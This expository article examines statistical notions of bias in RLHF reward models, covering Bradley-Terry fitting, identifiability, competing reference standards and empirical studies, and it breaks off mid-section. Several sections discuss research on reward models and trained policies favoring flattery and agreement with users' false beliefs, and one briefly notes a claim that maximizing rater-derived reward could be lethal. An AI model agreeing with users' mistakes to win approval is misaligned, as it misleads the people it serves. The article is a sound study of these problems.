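# What it would mean for a learned reward model to be unbiased

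## Reward models and what statisticians mean by bias

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for the response. Developers of AI systems, especially language models, use these scores to train their systems toward responses that people prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

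Researchers often call reward models biased, usually because they give overly high scores to long answers, to answers that flatter the user or agree with a mistaken belief, and to certain kinds of formatting. A score can be too high only relative to some correct score. People who work on reward models disagree about where correct scores come from, and this matters in practice because a correction that removes error by one standard can add error by another. Most of the terms in this dispute have exact statistical definitions, but whoever is doing the measuring still has to choose what counts as the correct score.

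### From pairs of responses to a score

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended question. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, a core reason the method works is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one.

To collect the data, a developer takes a language model that already follows instructions, samples two responses to the same prompt and shows them to an annotator, a person whose choices will train the reward model. The annotator follows written instructions to mark the better response. Some interfaces offer a graded scale, such as the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work, which ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Developers commonly reduce these grades to a simple choice between the two responses before training.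 Lambert points out that both responses may be wrong, in which case the choice records only which is less wrong. Some developers also use a second language model in place of people for some of the comparisons.

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one dates from 1952, when the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it for paired comparisons in general. Write r(a) and r(b) for the scores of two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a randomly drawn annotator picks a over b at

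P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

That probability is the win share of a over b, and r(a) − r(b) is the reward gap. The logistic function, usually written σ, converts the gap into the win share. A gap of 0 gives a win share of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Its inverse converts a win share p into a gap of log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the model a useful approximation, "not a law of nature".

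Training means adjusting the function r until the formula fits the recorded choices. For every comparison the training program computes

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and then nudges the model's parameters so that the average loss falls. An invented case shows where this leads. Response L is long and agrees with the user; response S is short and corrects them. Suppose annotators pick L in 60% of a very large number of comparisons. If the model scores the two equally, the average loss is 0.693. A gap of +2 in favor of L does worse, at 0.927, because the 40% of comparisons that S won now cost a great deal. The minimum, 0.673, lies where the predicted share equals the observed one: σ(gap) = 0.60, so the gap is log(0.60/0.40) = +0.405. The loss measures how well the scores forecast the choices, and nothing else.

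In practice r is a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the response, and no developer has thousands of votes on one pair. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modeling, where a given response usually appears in just one comparison, with a public chatbot leaderboard that compared 130 systems more than 1.7 million times. The network has to generalize, so its score for L depends on what it learned from long and agreeable responses to other prompts. A tendency that changes a few scattered choices across thousands of prompts can therefore become a regular feature of the scores.

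With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy, which is the AI system viewed as a distribution over responses. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the policy that training started with. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The best policy under this objective has a closed form:

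π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where x is the prompt, y the response and π_ref the starting policy. When β is small, small gaps count for a lot. If the starting policy produces L and S equally often and β is 0.1, a gap of +0.405 makes L about 58 times as likely as S, while a gap of −0.2 would make S about seven times as likely as L. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that errors which look minor in the reward model can grow at this step.

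A developer can also use a reward model more simply, by sampling many responses and keeping the one with the highest score, either to show to the user or for further training. Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, covers these uses of reward models alongside a newer kind of training that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Learned rewards matter most for tasks where no such check exists.

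Several methods skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the choices directly. The best known is direct preference optimization. Rafailov and colleagues solve the closed form above for r, which gives β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and put the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. The policy then contains an implicit reward. With many comparisons of L and S, the implicit reward gap between them approaches +0.405, as before, and users of the method face the same question about which choices the gap should match.

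### Bias, variance and consistency

In statistics, bias belongs to a procedure and a target taken together. The target, or estimand, is the quantity someone wants to know. An estimator is a rule for computing a guess at it from data. Write θ for the estimand, θ̂ for the estimator and E for the average over all the data sets that might have turned up. Then

bias = E[θ̂] − θ

variance = E[(θ̂ − E[θ̂])²]

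and the average squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance. An estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero whatever the true value of θ. It is consistent if, as the data grow without limit, the probability that it misses θ by more than any fixed amount falls to zero.

If L wins k of n comparisons, k/n is an unbiased estimator of its win share, because its average over repeated samples equals the true share. The fitted reward gap, log(k/(n − k)), is biased because the log odds are a curved function of the share, so their average generally differs from the log odds of the average share. With a true share of 0.60, the fitted gap exceeds the true gap of +0.405 by about 0.42/n on average, excluding the rare samples in which one response wins every time and the formula gives an infinite value. No other formula removes the bias entirely, because for a fixed n the expected value of any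 function of k is a polynomial in the true share, and the log odds are not a polynomial. A sensible claim that a reward model is unbiased is therefore about what happens when data are plentiful, which is strictly speaking a claim of consistency.

The small-sample bias hardly matters. With 100 comparisons it is about 0.004, while chance gives the estimated gap a standard deviation of about 0.20. With 10,000 comparisons, that standard deviation falls to 0.02. Both errors shrink as comparisons accumulate, but more comparisons don't correct an error that comes from asking the wrong people or asking them under the wrong conditions. The dispute over biased reward models is mostly about errors of this kind.

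Reducing bias can also increase a model's average squared error if it raises the variance enough. With only 20 comparisons of L and S, the fitted gap has a variance of roughly 0.21. A model that ignored the data and always output 0 would have a bias of −0.405 and no variance, so its average squared error would be 0.164, which is lower than the fitted model's. Engineers accept some bias in exchange for lower variance when they keep a model from fitting its data too closely. According to Lambert, they typically train a reward model for only one pass over its preference data to avoid overfitting.

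Sun and colleagues proved that the reward gaps a neural network learns converge to the true gaps over most of the space of responses, given enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward. The result requires the Bradley-Terry model to hold. In their account of that model, each response has a fixed true utility, and each annotator perceives it with a personal deviation added, then picks whichever response looks better. The difference between an annotator's two deviations follows a standard logistic distribution. Sun and colleagues call the deviation the annotator's "bias", but in the vocabulary above it is noise, since it favors neither response on average.

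Halpern and colleagues are more skeptical of that view, which treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one shared truth. If people disagree because they want different things, a single score has to combine their conflicting preferences, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model then works much like a voting rule.

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that the model arrives at the preferences of the people who supplied the data, which may not be the preferences anyone wanted to know. *What Is Your Estimand?* (2021), an article in the *American Sociological Review*, urges researchers to define a theoretical estimand without reference to any statistical model, and only then to connect it to an empirical estimand, a quantity that is informative about the theoretical one under stated assumptions. In RLHF, people disagree about the theoretical estimand,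 but the empirical one is fairly clearly the win share among the annotators on the pairs the developer showed them.

### What choices leave open

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Individual rewards are not identifiable from choices between responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the gaps between scores nor the predicted win shares, so no number of these choices can distinguish the old scores from the new. The added constant can differ from one prompt to the next. Rafailov and colleagues count two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and they show that equivalent functions imply the same choices and the same best policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward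 Learning*, analyze the problem for expert demonstrations as well as pairwise choices. They note that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even when the data are infinite.

It follows that "the model scores L too high" means nothing when said of L alone. One can say only that the gap between L and S is too large. The bias of a reward model is a bias in gaps:

bias(L, S) = E[r̂(L) − r̂(S)] − [r_ref(L) − r_ref(S)],

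where r̂ is the fitted reward and r_ref is the reference, the set of correct scores. A complaint about inflated scores for long answers is, on inspection, a complaint about the gaps between long and short answers to the same prompts. If annotators also compared responses to different prompts, their choices would tie the loose constants together and leave a single one for the whole model. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason against such comparisons, though developers seldom collect them.

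The size of a gap also depends on how noisy we assume the choices are. Under the standard logistic noise of the Bradley-Terry model, a win share of 0.60 means a gap of 0.405. If the difference between an annotator's deviations instead follows a standard Gaussian distribution, as in an older model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, the same share means a gap of 0.253. If the noise is logistic but has twice the spread, the gap doubles to 0.811. The spread can't be estimated from choices alone, because multiplying the spread and the utilities by the same factor leaves the win shares unchanged. A bias of 0.6 on the standard logistic scale is therefore a different number on another scale. For a single pair, the direction of the bias is the same under all these assumptions, since a higher win share always means a larger gap.

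### Candidates for the correct gap

The most literal reference for judging bias is the annotators' choices. On this view, a reward model is meant to predict which response annotators pick, and it is unbiased when the differences between its scores correctly predict how often annotators prefer one response to another.

That view doesn't easily account for the most common complaints. Lambert lists sycophancy and verbosity among the biases of preference data, and traces sycophancy to issues within people that labeling instructions tend not to cover. But if annotators pick the flattering answer, a model that gives flattery a high score has predicted their choices correctly. Someone who still calls the score biased must be comparing it with something else, often idealized preference, which is what people would prefer with better information, more time and fewer errors of reasoning.

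Others object to the choice of annotators. Professional workforces produce much of the data for the most popular systems, and Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, asks whether labels made at work carry over to the people who use the product. The developer may want the model to represent a different target population, such as all users or all citizens of a country. The reference is then an aggregate of that population's preferences, and computing it requires an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one ranking or score.

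Developers also write their own standard into the annotators' instructions. OpenAI's published instructions for InstructGPT, an early RLHF system, include pages of guidance on ranking responses as helpful, truthful and harmless. An annotator's sincere choice can be a mistake by such a standard. Lambert lists it as an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. The developers' standard fits a philosophical account on which bias is always a departure from some norm.

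### The long answer and the correction

L and S show how far these references can pull apart. Suppose people fall into two groups. Members of group A pick L 70% of the time, and members of group B pick it 20% of the time. The annotators are 80% A and 20% B, which is where the win share of 0.60 comes from:

0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60, so the gap is log(0.60/0.40) = +0.405.

The system's users are half A and half B. For them,

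0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.45, so the gap is log(0.45/0.55) = −0.201.

The annotators favor L and the users favor S only because the two populations contain different proportions of each group. A member of group A behaves the same way in either role.

Now let the annotators check the facts and think the matter over. On reflection, members of A would pick L 40% of the time and members of B 15%. Among the annotators this gives

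0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35, so the gap is log(0.35/0.65) = −0.619.

A reward model trained on plenty of data from these annotators outputs +0.405. An engineer who notices that it scores long, agreeable answers higher might correct it until L and S score the same, so that it outputs 0. The biases of the two models are as follows.

| Reference | L's win share | Correct gap | Bias of a model that outputs +0.405 | Bias of a model that outputs 0 |
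|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' choices | 0.60 | +0.405 | 0 | −0.405 |
| Users' choices | 0.45 | −0.201 | +0.606 | +0.201 |
| Annotators on reflection | 0.35 | −0.619 | +1.024 | +0.619 |

The original model is exactly right when judged against the annotators' choices, and the engineer's change made it worse. Under either of the other references, the change improved the model, but its scores still favor L too much. An output of 0 would be exactly right only for people who split evenly between the two responses, and none of the populations in the example does.

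We can also combine the references. Users on reflection would give L a share of 0.275 and a gap of −0.969, which puts the original model off by 1.375. The designers might set another figure, since an instruction that responses must correct a user's factual errors would push the gap well below zero regardless of anyone's taste. More comparisons from the same annotators would keep the original model's output closer to +0.405 without reducing any of these errors.

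## The view that an unbiased model matches its annotators' choices

A developer who trains a reward model has one record of what people prefer, a list of which response each annotator picked. The developer can only estimate what the annotators would have picked after a day of research, or what the whole public would have picked, and either estimate requires further assumptions. Using the annotators' choices as the reference means measuring bias against observed data. By this standard, a reward model is unbiased when its reward gaps match the annotators' win shares on every pair. For L and S, the long agreeable answer and the short correction, that means a gap of +0.405.

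On this view, bias in a reward model is comparable to bias in an election poll. A poll is biased if it systematically misses how people vote, whether or not they vote wisely. Once the votes are counted, anyone can see whether the poll was wrong. A developer can test a reward model in a similar way by setting aside some of the annotators' comparisons before training and checking the model's predictions against them. Claims about what people would want on reflection are much harder to check.

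An engineer who fits the annotators' choices also passes on their opinions instead of adding a personal one, as marking down long answers would. This neutrality is limited, because it begins only after somebody has recruited the annotators, written their instructions and picked the prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that labels can come from ordinary annotators, experts, other AI systems or programs that check answers, and that this decision determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. The definition also assumes that win shares stay stable long enough to be measured, which is disputed.

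### Checking predictions against held-out choices

The simplest test is to count how often the model gives the higher score to the response that people picked. *DualEval* (2026) reports this figure for two reward models on prompts from a chatbot arena, using only pairs where people chose a clear winner. A proprietary model predicted the winner in 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs and 73.9% of 195 coding pairs. A public model was right in 70.8% and 57.3%, respectively.

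Such figures are hard to interpret alone because people disagree. If 60% of annotators pick L, no model can predict more than 60% of the choices between L and S, and a model with a gap of +0.1 does as well as one with a gap of +5. Accuracy depends on the order of the scores but not on their size, so *From Approximation to Emergence* calls for calibration as well.

A calibrated model's predicted shares match annotators' choices on average. Among all the pairs for which it predicts 70%, annotators pick the favored response 70% of the time. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, show that a model which predicts every win share correctly must be calibrated, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose annotators split 90 to 10 on half of the pairs and evenly on the rest. A model that predicts 70% for every pair is calibrated, yet it outputs a reward gap of 0.85 where the right gaps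 are 2.20 and 0. On the evenly split pairs alone, it isn't calibrated. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) makes the general points that calibration does not guarantee an unbiased reward and that calibration on one selection of pairs need not carry over to another.

A stricter test asks for a match pair by pair. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, measure this by the squared difference between the predicted and the true share, averaged over pairs. Nobody knows the true share, so a tester has to use the share observed among m annotators, and this raises the expected score:

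E[(q − p̂)²] = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/m,

where q is the prediction, p the true share and p̂ the observed one. The held-out error is therefore a biased estimate of the true error, as Halpern and colleagues note. With a true share of 0.60 and three annotators, the last term is 0.08, so a perfect model scores as badly as a model that is off by 28 percentage points would score against the true share. The term is the same for every model tested on the same pairs, so a ranking of models by this test is still fair.

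*Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), a study of AI judges that choose between charts, likewise allows for some error even in a perfect judge. Its baseline is a simulated judge that is perfectly calibrated but votes only ten times on each pair, so its results differ from the human panel's by chance alone. On agreement, frontier models were roughly four times as far from the panel as the simulated judge was. The study had only 24 pairs, too few to rank the models.

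When several annotators have judged the same pair, developers often discard the win share before training and keep only the majority verdict. This inflates the gap the model learns, and the inflation grows with the number of annotators. If L's true share is 0.60, L wins the majority among three annotators 64.8% of the time, so a model trained on majority labels learns a gap of +0.61 instead of +0.405. With five annotators, it learns +0.77.

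Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied how reward models treat contested pairs, using every individual label from two datasets. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, setting aside pairs where nobody saw more than a slight difference. The researchers then trained Bradley-Terry reward models on either majority labels or all labels. On MultiPref pairs where the annotators agreed, the majority-label model predicted on average that 79% of annotators would choose the response it favored, and the all-label model predicted 67%. The models were about as decisive on pairs that divided the annotators, even when trained on all labels. Training on all labels made the model less confident overall without teaching it which pairs people disagree about, so it still failed to match the annotators' choices.

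### Why no estimate of the gap is exactly unbiased

Even with a perfect noise model and ideal annotators, no training method can produce reward gaps that are unbiased in the strict sense. For a fixed number of comparisons n, each with two outcomes, there are at most 2ⁿ possible data sets. If the method always outputs a finite gap, one data set gives the largest gap, M. The expected output is a weighted average over the data sets, so it can't exceed M. But the true gap can be any number, and whenever it is larger than M, the method underestimates it on average.

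The usual plug-in estimate, log(k/(n − k)) when k of n annotators pick the favored response, doesn't meet the condition of finite output. With five annotators and a true win share of 0.70, the true gap is 0.847. All five pick the favored response about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ = 0.168), which makes the estimate infinite. In about one sample in 400, all five pick the other response and the estimate is minus infinity, so its average is undefined. A common repair is to add half a vote to each side, which limits the estimate to at most log(5.5/0.5) = 2.40. This works well at a share of 0.70, where the average estimate is 0.82. But at a share of 0.99, the average estimate is 2.33 and the true gap is 4.60.

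Knowing in advance that the true gap is moderate would not help, because the log odds are still not a polynomial in the true share. *V-ECE* (2026) credits the full result to Paul Halmos in 1946: with n yes-or-no observations, a quantity has an unbiased estimator if and only if it is a polynomial of degree n or less in the true share, so the share itself has one. *V-ECE* applies this result to the tests in the previous section and shows that the absolute calibration error has no unbiased estimator, even for a model that always predicts 50%.

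There is a way out, if one can keep asking. Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, collects votes until one response has won r times, which takes N₁ votes, and then collects fresh votes until it has lost r times, which takes N₂. With r at least 2, the estimate

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N₂ − 1)) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N₁ − 1))

is exactly unbiased for the log odds. It escapes the argument above because the number of votes has no upper limit. The average number needed is r/(p(1 − p)), which for r = 2 comes to about 8 votes at a share of 0.60 and about 200 at a share of 0.99. Nobody trains language models this way, since a typical response appears in a single comparison.

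People who hold this view can accept the impossibility. They can say that the model only has to get the predicted win share right, or they can ask only for consistency, in which case it matters how fast the bias shrinks as the data grows.

### Top scores too low, bottom scores too high

The speed depends on a detail of the fitting procedure. Wang, Shah and Ravi (2019), in *Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, studied leagues in which every item meets every other item k times and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. The true scores are known to lie between −B and B, and the standard estimate is the set of scores in that range that makes the observed results most likely. Without some limit on the scores, an item that won every comparison would get an infinite score.

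One simulation used 25 items with true scores spaced evenly from −1 to 1 and five comparisons per pair, and was repeated 5,000 times. The standard estimate was systematically too low for the best items and too high for the worst. This happens because estimates are limited to the range from −B to B. If an item's true score is exactly B, chance sometimes pushes its estimate below B but can never push it above, so its average estimate is below B.

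Wang and colleagues proposed a small change to the standard estimate, allowing a wider range than the true scores need. In the simulation, widening the range to −2 to 2 greatly reduced the largest bias. They proved that with d items and k comparisons per pair, the worst bias of the standard estimate is at least of order 1/√(dk), while widening the range by any fixed amount makes it at most of order 1/(dk), up to logarithmic factors. Multiplying k by 100 therefore cuts the first bound by a factor of 10 and the second by nearly 100. The average squared error stays of order 1/k under both procedures, which is the best possible rate.

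A wider range helps because two errors then partly cancel. The limit pushes high scores down, while the curve of the log odds pushes them up. If the observed share is 0.90 instead of 0.70, the estimated gap rises by 1.35, but if it is 0.50, the gap falls by only 0.85. The first error dominates with the tight limit, and the second dominates with no limit, which also occasionally produces infinite estimates. Wang and colleagues advise practitioners who have to guess the range to err on the side of a wider one.

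The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and reward models are not leagues of 25 items. Still, engineers limit the size of scores in various ways, including the short training runs that prevent overfitting, and this very likely compresses the gaps between very good and very bad responses at least sometimes. The direction isn't certain, because Wang and colleagues cite work on high-dimensional logistic regression without such a limit, where the estimates exaggerate large coefficients and are not consistent.

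### Errors that more comparisons can leave in place

The biases so far come from having too few comparisons. Others can survive any number of them. Suppose that people often see no difference between two responses, but the interface makes them choose, so they pick at random. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens when a developer fits the ordinary Bradley-Terry model to such choices. If the true gap is Δ, unlimited data give a fitted gap of

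Δ + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−Δ)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−Δ))],

where θ ≥ 1 measures how readily people see ties. The added term always has the opposite sign to Δ, so the fitted gap is too small, by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)). With θ = 3, people see a tie half the time between equally good responses, and a true gap of 1 becomes a fitted gap of 0.77.

Someone who cares only about choices can ignore this, because a gap of 0.77 correctly predicts that 68% of annotators will pick the better response when forced. But with three responses, the gaps can be inconsistent. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, matching the forced choices requires a gap of 0.77 for each of those pairs and 1.61 between A and C. The first two gaps add up to 1.54, so no set of scores satisfies all three, although here the resulting error in the predicted share is only about one percentage point. In experiments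 by Liu and colleagues, training with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties worked better than training with the ordinary one. However, they had no suitable human data with ties and used ties labeled by language models, so how much this matters in practice is unclear.

A score can match annotators' choices even less well when their preferences are circular. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this happens when different attributes decide different comparisons. Suppose 60% of annotators pick A over B, 60% pick B over C and 60% pick C over A. To predict these choices, the model would have to score the preferred response in each pair 0.405 higher than the other. But the differences A − B, B − C and C − A always sum to zero, so they can't all be 0.405. However many comparisons it is trained on, the best the model can do is give all three responses the same score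 and predict 50% for every pair.

The proof by Li and colleagues that suitable training recovers the true win shares assumes that the model can express them. Restricting a model to a single score per item can worsen calibration, as *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found on two datasets of rankings, one about movies and one about politics. Classifiers trained separately for each pair of items were well calibrated, but calibration became poor when the researchers converted the same predictions into single scores.

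One remedy is to use several reward functions instead of a single score. Halpern and colleagues train the functions so that the share that rank L above S matches the share of annotators who do. They prove that the number of functions needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, although finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt.

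The language model from which a reward model starts is another source of error. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They used each model to score every word-piece in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists associate with agency (success, skill) or with communion (love, friendship). On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The top ten answers from Gemma-based models included on average five communion words and no agency words, while those from Llama-based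 models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training.

Those ten models differed in other ways too, so the team trained its own from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the two was widest at the start, then narrowed and levelled off about a third of the way through. In further runs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the difference, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to offset it. Models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. A striking difference also remained between two outside models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developers deliberately preserved features of the base model during training, so they are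 weaker evidence that data alone can't remove the difference.

The experiment compares reward models with one another and not with people's answers to the same questions, so it doesn't show which family is closer to the annotators. But if two models learned from the same choices and disagree, they can't both match those annotators' win shares. The most likely explanation is that ordinary preference data contain little evidence about whether love is greater than freedom, and that without such evidence the reward model's answer comes from the starting model. More comparisons of the same kind would help only to the extent that they cover such questions.

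### Surface features that models overweight

The view is most useful in practice for disputes about length, formatting and flattery, because it asks whether a model favors these features more than people do, rather than whether it favors them at all. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this difference in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

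They had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, then had the result rewritten back as the baseline, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. For each feature, they showed people 100 such pairs, collected three judgments per pair, and compared the majority verdict with the scores of four open reward models. They also tested three commercial language models as judges. They write that an ideal model should pick the exaggerated version about as often as people do, which is the reference this view uses.

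On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and the verdict was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. The models picked the version with list structure 89.5% of the time, but people liked it about as much, so the high rate alone does not show a bias.

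Bharadwaj and colleagues call the 39.4% a miscalibration rate, but it counts disagreements with a majority of three judges and doesn't measure how well the model predicts the share of people who prefer each response. Some disagreement is unavoidable on that measure. If 60% of people prefer one version, a model that always picks that version will still disagree with a three-person majority 35% of the time. The judges also weren't the people whose preferences make up the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, when only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. So the reward models' preference for jargon partly reflects their training data, though it is stronger than the preference in the data, and the judges hired for the study liked jargon less.

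The researchers addressed this by adding training pairs. Where neither response in a comparison showed the feature, they had a language model rewrite the rejected response to exaggerate it, then labeled the original winner as better than the rewrite. After further training on these pairs, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between how often models and people picked the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement was largest for vagueness, at 22.8 points, followed by jargon at 17.1 and length at 3.4.

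The correction increased disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues explain that the original models already picked structured answers as often as people did, and flattering answers less often, so training against these features moved the models' choices further from people's. No annotator had compared the new pairs. The researchers labeled them on the assumption that more of the feature is worse, and nothing in the method stops the correction once the model picks the feature as often as people do. Other corrections for length and format have the same problem.

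### When annotators really like the long answer

On this view, if 60% of annotators who read both answers pick L, then L deserves its higher score, however much of its appeal comes from length or agreement. The model is biased toward L only if it scores L more than 0.405 above the other answer. A policy trained on a gap of exactly 0.405 with a weak penalty may still produce L almost every time.

For length, this is easier to accept than it first sounds. When Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements between annotators by cause, verbosity figured in 38% of the cases they examined in one dataset and 44% in the other, more than any other cause. In one of their examples, a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. Some people want the factors laid out and others want a quick reply, and neither group is clearly wrong.

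This view is harder to accept when the bias is toward flattery. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people picked the sycophantic answer about half the time, while the commercial language models used as judges picked it 75 to 85% of the time. Measured against those people, the judges are biased toward flattery. If the researchers had recruited people who picked flattery 80% of the time, the same judges with the same outputs would have matched them closely, and a developer could have reported little or no bias. Those annotators may well have missed a mistake in the flattering answer, but because their choices are the reference, a model that reproduced the mistake perfectly would have zero bias.

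## The view that an unbiased model matches what people would prefer on reflection

Suppose an annotator picks L, the long agreeable answer, over S, the short correction, and later learns that L repeated the user's factual error. Most people would say they had made a mistake rather than conclude that they prefer false answers. On the view that a reward model should match what people would prefer on reflection, a developer should accept that explanation and treat the original choice as misleading evidence of what the annotator wanted from an answer.

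On this view, bias is measured against idealized preference, so the correct gap between L and S is −0.619. A model that outputs +0.405 is biased toward L, however well it predicts the recorded choices.

The comparison with an election poll overlooks that votes and annotations serve different purposes. An election exists to count votes, so a misinformed vote still counts. Developers collect annotations to find out which answers are better. Annotators judge this poorly when they are tired, hurried, short of facts or pleased by flattery, so a model that copies their judgments perfectly also copies their mistakes.

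### Errors that follow a pattern

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this argument bluntly in point 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on why advanced AI may prove lethal. He claims that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a model that learns faithfully from their feedback learns an inaccurate description of what they prefer.

The argument depends on the errors being systematic. Suppose that annotators would choose L 35% of the time on reflection, but that they decide one comparison in five by tossing a coin. The observed share for L is then 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.38, and the gap shrinks from −0.619 to −0.490, but S still scores higher. Suppose instead that annotators who don't check the facts tend to believe the more confident answer. Their errors all favor L, and enough of them will raise its share to 60% and reverse the ranking.

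A model can also learn the errors that annotators make regularly. If annotators overlook mistakes mainly in long answers on technical subjects, a model that has learned this pattern will predict their choices better than one that tracks accuracy. A larger model or data set can then improve the predictions while moving the scores further from what the annotators would prefer on reflection.

Yudkowsky gives no measurements, so we can't learn from point 20 how large the errors are. He also makes a much stronger claim there, that perfectly maximizing the rewards people assign would kill them. That claim depends on what optimization does to a biased score. The claim about bias is easier to test, at least where someone can independently establish what the annotators missed.

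### How a taste for agreement becomes a reward gap

Agreement with a mistaken user is a good test case, because the facts settle who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, follow this error from the annotators' choices to the trained policy. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and they divide the possible responses into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. A mixed pair contains one response of each kind. The mixed-pair bias statistic is

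B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over mixed pairs,

where P is the win share of the agreeing response and the responses come from the starting policy. If L and S were the only two responses, B would be +0.405.

Their theorem about reward learning assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that comparisons are unlimited. Under these assumptions, agreeing responses receive a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when B is positive. This is because the fitted model matches every win share, so the log odds for each mixed pair equal the reward gap for that pair. Averaging both over all mixed pairs shows that B equals the difference between the two average rewards.

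A reward model can give agreement a lower average reward than correction even if annotators pick the agreeing response most of the time, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing responses are mildly flattering and win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of these comparisons overall, but its average log odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.095, so its average reward is slightly lower.

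When the Bradley-Terry model holds only roughly, Shapira and colleagues prove that the average gap is at least

B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)),

where ε is the model's average error in predicting win shares on mixed pairs, and every true and predicted share lies between δ and 1 − δ. With shares between 0.1 and 0.9 and an average error of two percentage points, B has to exceed 0.22 before the theorem guarantees a gap in favor of agreement. The caution is necessary. They construct a case with four responses and inconsistent preferences in which B is +0.316 but the best-fitting rewards favor correction by 0.066.

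Annotators may favor a response that agrees with a user's false belief because they find it kinder or more supportive, even if they know better, or because they share the misconception. If the second cause matters much, the bias should be strongest when annotators judge responses to their own prompts, and using separate annotators should reduce it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. Only the second cause is plainly a factual error. An annotator who knows the user is wrong and still prefers the gentle answer might stand by that choice on reflection.

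### What training does with the gap

Training against the reward model can then increase agreement. Let p be the probability that the starting policy agrees with the false belief, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting responses, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from that policy. Under the best policy, the probability of agreement changes by

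p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀).

Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ exceeds m₀. If the starting policy produces L and S equally often, the gap is +0.405, and β = 1, the probability of L rises from 50% to 60%.

Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting policy is confident of the facts, which they say effectively eliminates the amplification. This is true only of weak optimization. If L starts at 1%, training with β = 1 raises it to 1.5%, but training with β = 0.1 raises it to 37%.

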